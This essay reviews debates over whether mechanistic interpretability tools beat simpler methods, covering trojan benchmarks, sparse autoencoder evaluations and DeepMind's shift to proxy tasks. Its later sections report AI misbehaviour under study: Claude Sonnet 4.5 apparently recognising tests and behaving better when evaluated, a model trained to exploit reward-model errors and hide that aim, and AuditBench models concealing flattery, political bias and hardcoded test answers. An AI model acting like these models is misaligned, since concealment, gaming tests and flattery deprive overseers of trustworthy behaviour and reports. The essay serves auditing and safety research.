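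Casper accepted this solution "with an asterisk" and drew the pessimistic lesson that if networks mostly interpolate between examples, researchers who look for neat programs inside them are looking for the wrong thing. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not see this as a loss for the field. They had wanted to know what the network does, and expected that knowing the original rule would not help them predict its behavior any better. By an engineer's standard their view is stronger, because an engineer has to deal with the network, not the rule behind its training data. Casper's lesson is a stronger argument against the hope of extracting new knowledge about the world from a trained model.

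*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* proposes that the network does follow a coherent algorithm, contrary to the claim that it had no neat program. If we draw the pairs as a grid of red and blue squares, each row has one of six patterns, such as blue and then red. The network combines simple operations, like colouring the right-hand part of a row blue. Four deliberately chosen neurons out of 1,024 were enough to match 98.7% of the network's labels. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected nothing of interest in the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the input, but this later analysis found two parts of it that mattered. Its author had not independently validated the whole account. Still, people disagreed about whether a one-layer network contained an algorithm, even though they could examine every number in it.

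A commenter on *Takeaways* defended toy problems because they take few resources, are open to more people and isolate one difficulty at a time. Casper wanted future challenges to be less artificial, and his next contest asked entrants to find trojans in a realistic image classifier. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries by the time the contest closed in March 2024. Toy puzzles have also continued. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* has published a small network every month, apart from a summer break in 2026, with tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten.

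### From reverse-engineering to proxy tasks

By 2025, some of the field's defenders were conceding much. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answered six sceptical positions ahead of a meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire. Some sceptics doubt that anyone can understand neural networks. Potts replied that humans built these systems, which should make them easier to study than living things, and that biologists have not given up. Other sceptics see no improvements coming from the research. In response, he listed better image classifiers and new language-model designs inspired by the discovery of induction heads, among other examples.

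Casper had cited induction heads, the subject of that last example, as a mechanism too simple to matter. This toy finding did lead to engineering, but it produced better models rather than better ways of finding faults in them. Potts said he still had no success story to point to on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as is publicly known, circuit analysis was not involved. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. He also urged researchers to analyse problems that matter, and not only toy ones chosen to show off a method.

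In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing the complete reverse-engineering of networks, citing disappointing progress by itself and others. The team now starts from a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then chooses a proxy task, a test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and invents something more complex only if those fail. The team still welcomes curiosity-driven projects, but aims to limit the exploration to two weeks and then look for a task that can validate the result.

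The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that its rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had learned to recognise tests. Using a single pair of contrasting prompts, Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with being evaluated. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They got this practical result on a leading model with a very incomplete understanding of it. The DeepMind team acknowledge that it is hard to show that such a change removed the model's awareness of the test rather than disrupting the model in some other way. They also grant that the work isn't really mechanistic interpretability, though it drew on the skills of people who do it.

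The programme adopts much of Casper's position. The team want people to judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by how much it helps with tasks, and they regret spending much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures whose practical meaning was unclear. They report that AI agents can now carry out some investigations, which is part of the automation Casper asked for. They also list superposition among the obstacles that still put reverse-engineering far out of reach. Nearly three years earlier, Nanda and Chan had named it as the first obstacle to overcome.

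Nanda, who leads the team, has changed position accordingly. In 2025 Nanda wrote in a personal capacity that current lines of research, including interpretability, would not produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, and that interpretability should be one of several layers of defence.

### The remaining case for ambition

The DeepMind team call ambitious work one bet among several and admit that it might succeed with more time. They base their advice on the assumption that research should be useful within about ten years, and they give particular weight to the chance that very powerful AI arrives in two to five years. Someone who expects to have much longer has less reason to follow that advice. The team also warn that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" could pass its benchmark but miss real deception.

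How much justification a project needs in advance is still an open question. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online discussion, asked whether research must have a detailed route to impact, or whether it is enough for the work to seem promising and get some feedback from reality. Casper's standard is between these, because he asks only for a plausible story. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review whose authors include both Casper and Nanda, agrees that the methods themselves have to improve before many of the practical benefits can arrive.

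Critics doubt that a full explanation is possible even in principle. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a terabyte-sized model may not compress into anything short enough for a person to grasp. Even small networks have proved hard to explain. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they had tried to reverse-engineer small networks that read handwritten digits, found it harder than expected, and moved on to language models. A network with no hidden layer was fairly straightforward, but with a single hidden layer, the neurons looked inscrutable. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did explain a digit network, but it had learned an artificial rule based on a single picture.

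These failures give researchers a reason other than convenience to keep studying tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that no one has fully explained yet. ARC treats an explanation as a way to estimate a model's average error from its mechanism, and compares the accuracy of that estimate with the accuracy of running the model on sample inputs using the same amount of compute. Engineers don't need this done for such small networks, but the test has a baseline, so an explanation can fail it.

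## Whether the tools beat simpler methods

In the last and shortest complaint in EIS III, Casper wrote that people should do more practical work because the point of an interpretability tool is to use it in the real world. He added that working tools would help people in AI governance think concretely about what standards to set. By the single standard he set in EIS II, a working tool also has to beat simpler methods, such as asking the model a question or searching its training data.

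### The trojan benchmark

EIS III offered one comparison of this kind, a benchmark then called *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) presented a later version in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes by tampering with a small share of the training images. For example, they relabelled photographs that happened to contain a fork as "cicada", until the network often called pictures with forks cicadas. Four of the triggers were everyday objects like the fork, four were small pictures pasted onto the image, and four were visual styles, such as wood grain, applied to the whole image.

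They then tried nine methods that produce images meant to push the network towards a chosen answer. If the network associates forks with cicadas, an image tuned to get the answer "cicada" might show something like a fork. A thousand people, in groups of 100, tried to pick each trojan's trigger from eight options after seeing the images from one method or from all nine. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

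With the best single method, people got the right answer 49% of the time. They did better when they saw all nine, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it only weakly supports Casper's advice to combine tools. None of the methods worked in general for the styles.

In a separate experiment, Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image a network relied on. They made the task easy by supplying images in which the trigger was visible. Most still struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and uses no information about the network.

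The main test has no such baseline. It compares interpretability methods with one another and with guessing, but not with any other way of finding a trojan. It is also easier than real debugging, because it supplies a list of eight possible answers that includes the right one, and because networks tend to learn trojans more strongly than ordinary faults. Casper and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how much failing the test should count against a tool. Three of the four best methods were Casper's own, and two of those were introduced in the same paper as the test. Casper had objected to researchers evaluating their methods with tests they made themselves, and this is close to that, although his test was open to anyone.

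*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one team beat the 49% record by improving a method from the original paper. Entrants also looked for four secret trojans, whose triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two entries identified all four, but both used comparisons with a clean network, which someone checking a model for unknown faults may not have. The style trojans remained unsolved. The argument about usefulness has since moved to language models and, above all, to sparse autoencoders.

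### Ten predictions about one paper

Casper made ten predictions about Anthropic's next sparse autoencoder paper on 5 May 2024. The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* lists them. He was almost sure that people would look at what activated the features and judge whether it seemed coherent (99%), and that the researchers would turn some hand-picked features up or down (95%). He also expected a hand-picked example of a useful type of task (80%).

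He gave the other seven between 5% and 25%. Most required the method to compete with another approach. One was to find and remove a harmful behaviour at least as well as screening the training data would (25%). Another was to fix a fault that never appeared in the autoencoder's training data (5%).

By Casper's count, the paper achieved the first three and none of the rest. His scoring rule gave 1 − p points for each thing that happened and −p for each that did not, where p was his probability. The three successes added 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, and the seven failures subtracted a total of 1, for a score of −0.74. This equals the number of achievements he saw, 3, minus the number he expected, 3.74, which is the sum of his probabilities.

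That is a small shortfall. If the ten events were independent, Casper's probabilities gave about a one in three chance that none of the seven harder ones would happen. He pointed out that everything he had rated above 50% came true and nothing he had rated below 50% did. The score is weak evidence of whether the paper was a disappointment. More usefully, he observed that Anthropic had not compared its edits with any other way of changing a model's behaviour.

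### The charge of safety washing

Casper went further in EIS XIII and wondered whether "safety washing" (doing research to look responsible) explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. He cited a policy memo that treated the problem of understanding AI as solved, and the promotion around each paper, including a *New York Times* article published alongside this one.

One commenter took the memo to be a document in which the investment firm a16z claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. The commenter thought it unfair to blame Anthropic for this, since Chris Olah had told the *Times* that many challenges remained. Another commenter agreed that a16z was at fault. Casper called these points "basically fair", but still thought broad claims about interpretable features in large models contributed to the misconception.

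Others defended the research. One argued that it was important to learn whether the method worked on a large model, and that outsiders could run many of the missing tests but not the scaling experiment. Another asked whether steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, was already a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers had found convenient features and then chosen edits to suit them. He wanted them to start with a list of edits that someone else had drawn up. He also conceded that a fair comparison would be hard, because a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computing power to train before anyone can use it to make an edit.

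The commenters argued more convincingly about motives. Ordinary scientific enthusiasm explains the publicity and missing baselines just as well as the motives Casper suggested, and he offered no evidence to distinguish between the two explanations. The complaint about baselines doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and nobody in the exchange supplied a baseline.

### Five tiers of rigour

Later in 2024, in part 14 of his interpretability sequence, Casper sorted interpretability research into five tiers. The lowest is "pontification", where researchers simply assert what their results mean. The second is basic science, where they make a prediction from an interpretation and confirm it. The third is for toy-sized or hand-picked demonstrations of a useful type of task, and he put Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration there. Work in the fourth tier has to do something useful that other machine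 learning techniques can't do, or can't do as well. The fifth requires a net benefit to safety.

Casper thought researchers had barely reached the fourth tier. His example was the 2023 AlphaZero study, in which Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from the program and taught them to skilled players. He called it perhaps the most impressive interpretability research to date, and he ranked it so high because the result "may have been hard to achieve in some other way". His definition requires a convincing demonstration, which is a stricter standard. His tests in EIS III had excluded such work, so he had evidently become more generous about what counts as useful.

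Casper raised a new worry in the fifth tier, writing that he had perhaps focused too much on whether the tools would fail and too little on what would happen if they worked, since companies could also use them to make models more capable. On this view, beating a baseline isn't enough to justify the research on safety grounds.

Casper also made eight new predictions about the next sparse autoencoder paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that the probabilities added up to 165% but should have totalled well under 100%, because his team would probably publish a good result on any one of the eight by itself. He recommended predicting what would happen by a fixed date instead. Casper replied that expecting 1.65 achievements didn't seem crazy to him, but promised not to complain much if the next paper did one thing really well.

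Shah's objection also applies to the score of −0.74, which partly depends on how much Anthropic chose to put in one paper. The Manifold market avoided this problem because it depended on whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the original ten within a year, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025. Eight was a demanding threshold, though, and the market's creator only presumed that nobody had met it and invited objections.

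### Steering and detection in 2025

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the kind of comparison Casper had wanted. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features for two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and set two tasks.

The steering task was to make a model work a given concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it used the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. Wu and colleagues combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low. The detection task was to tell whether a passage contained the concept. On this task, a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

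| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat sparse autoencoders at both detecting concepts and steering the model. It takes the model's average internal activity on texts with a concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. The result is a direction in the model's activity. Researchers can detect the concept by measuring how far the activity on a new text points that way, or add the direction to the activity to steer the model.

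Part of the problem was the labels, which were generated automatically and, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, were often shallow. When they instead used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917. But counting the words in a passage scored 0.914, and the steering score slipped to 0.157 with the newly chosen features.

Christopher Potts, a co-author of *AxBench*, had earlier suggested to Casper that the family of methods ReFT-r1 belongs to might count as fourth-tier work, because interpretability findings inspired those methods. But Casper thought the connection was mostly inspiration. In these results, ReFT-r1 came closer than any other steering method to matching ordinary further training, but prompting still did much better on average.

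Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. They labelled features by matching them to the tags on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". On several of the forums, sparse autoencoders with these labels steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still not as well as prompting.

This shows that bad labels had held the method back, but not quite that it equals LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the earlier experiment, which used different concepts. Prompting did better on the new concepts than on the old ones, perhaps because the new ones were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. Their procedure also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas an engineer usually starts with a behaviour to change and may not find a feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as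 "controlled damage" and see more value in it for research than for products.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view of sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that when the team already knew which concept to detect or change, sparse autoencoders performed worse than "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activity, and a linear probe is a simple classifier trained on that activity. But Nanda found sparse autoencoders "actually pretty great" when the team didn't know what was going on in a model and wanted ideas.

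Steering vectors and probes also work on a model's insides, so their success counts against sparse autoencoders but not against looking inside models. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used a simple steering vector to suppress the model's apparent awareness of being tested. Nanda's distinction also suggests that a fairer test of sparse autoencoders would be a search for something nobody has described in advance.

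### The auditing game

Anthropic had run a search of this kind in March 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a secret objective and challenged four teams to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues wrote fictional documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate in them, and trained the chatbot on these documents. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits. Further training taught it not to admit this aim.

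| Team | Access | Sparse autoencoders | Hours of work | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Allowed | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Allowed | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model weights and training data | Not allowed | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Could only query the model | Not available | More than 70 | No |

The hours are totals for each team's members, up to when they found the fictional documents or, for team 4, gave up. One researcher accounts for all of team 1's time. He or she fed the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of them responded to text about errors in reward models. Team 3 made the model begin its answers as if writing private notes about what not to mention. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models, and the team planned to search the training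 data for the term. A coincidence of fictional names led the team to the documents slightly sooner.

Three of the four teams won, but the comparison between them doesn't show that interpretability succeeded. Team 3 won without looking inside the model, and took less time than one of the teams with sparse autoencoders. Team 4 had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure could be due to lacking either one. The lack of data seems the more likely cause, since every winning team succeeded by finding the documents.

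To check team 1's win against a baseline, Marks and colleagues then put the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. It found the incriminating documents just as well. Only about one document in 10,000 was incriminating, but those documents were about AI systems misbehaving, and so was the query.

A harder case favours sparse autoencoders. Suppose an auditor notices that the model has put chocolate in an omelette. According to the shorter account on the forum LessWrong, also called *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, searching the training data with the recipe only finds more recipes. The autoencoder features active while the model writes the recipe include some about errors in reward models, and switching these on and off shows that they help cause the model to add chocolate. This is an advantage over searching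 the training data, and the kind of causal evidence Casper had asked for. But the researchers found it after the auditing game, when they already knew the answer. They concluded that they could not yet tell from their work whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

### Auditing by AI agents in 2026

A game with four teams is too small to rank tools, and people who know the secret can't play it again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They trained each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, into four models, varying how the model learned the behaviour and how it learned to conceal it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's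 ten final guesses was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. It had a second AI write many fragments of text for the model to continue outside the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have, which gave the agent false leads.

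Sparse autoencoders had one clear success. On a model that had learned to criticise AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs by revealing features about regulation and government. But two of the tools that work only through prompts each raised it to 15 on the same model.

These results come closer to settling Casper's complaint than his own benchmark did, because methods that look inside the model had to compete with methods that don't. But a better investigator might get more from the same tools, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use good evidence. On a model that cheated at programming tests by hardcoding the answers, sparse autoencoders revealed features about the format of programming problems, yet the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The features also came from 50 standard prompts, whereas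 the winner of Anthropic's auditing game had chosen the prompt that revealed the secret.

Nearly all of the prompting tools' advantage came from models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. Among the models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training in concealment, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Neither side of the argument has a tool that works on this harder kind of model, and nobody knows which kind a truly deceptive AI would resemble.

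*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, May 2026) argues that the field mainly lacks evaluation criteria, not new methods. It proposes judging interpretability by how far it enables concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. This is nearly the same as Casper's 2023 position, but the standard doesn't itself require a comparison with simpler methods. Team 1's discovery in the auditing game would meet it, even though someone could have made the same discovery with a search engine.
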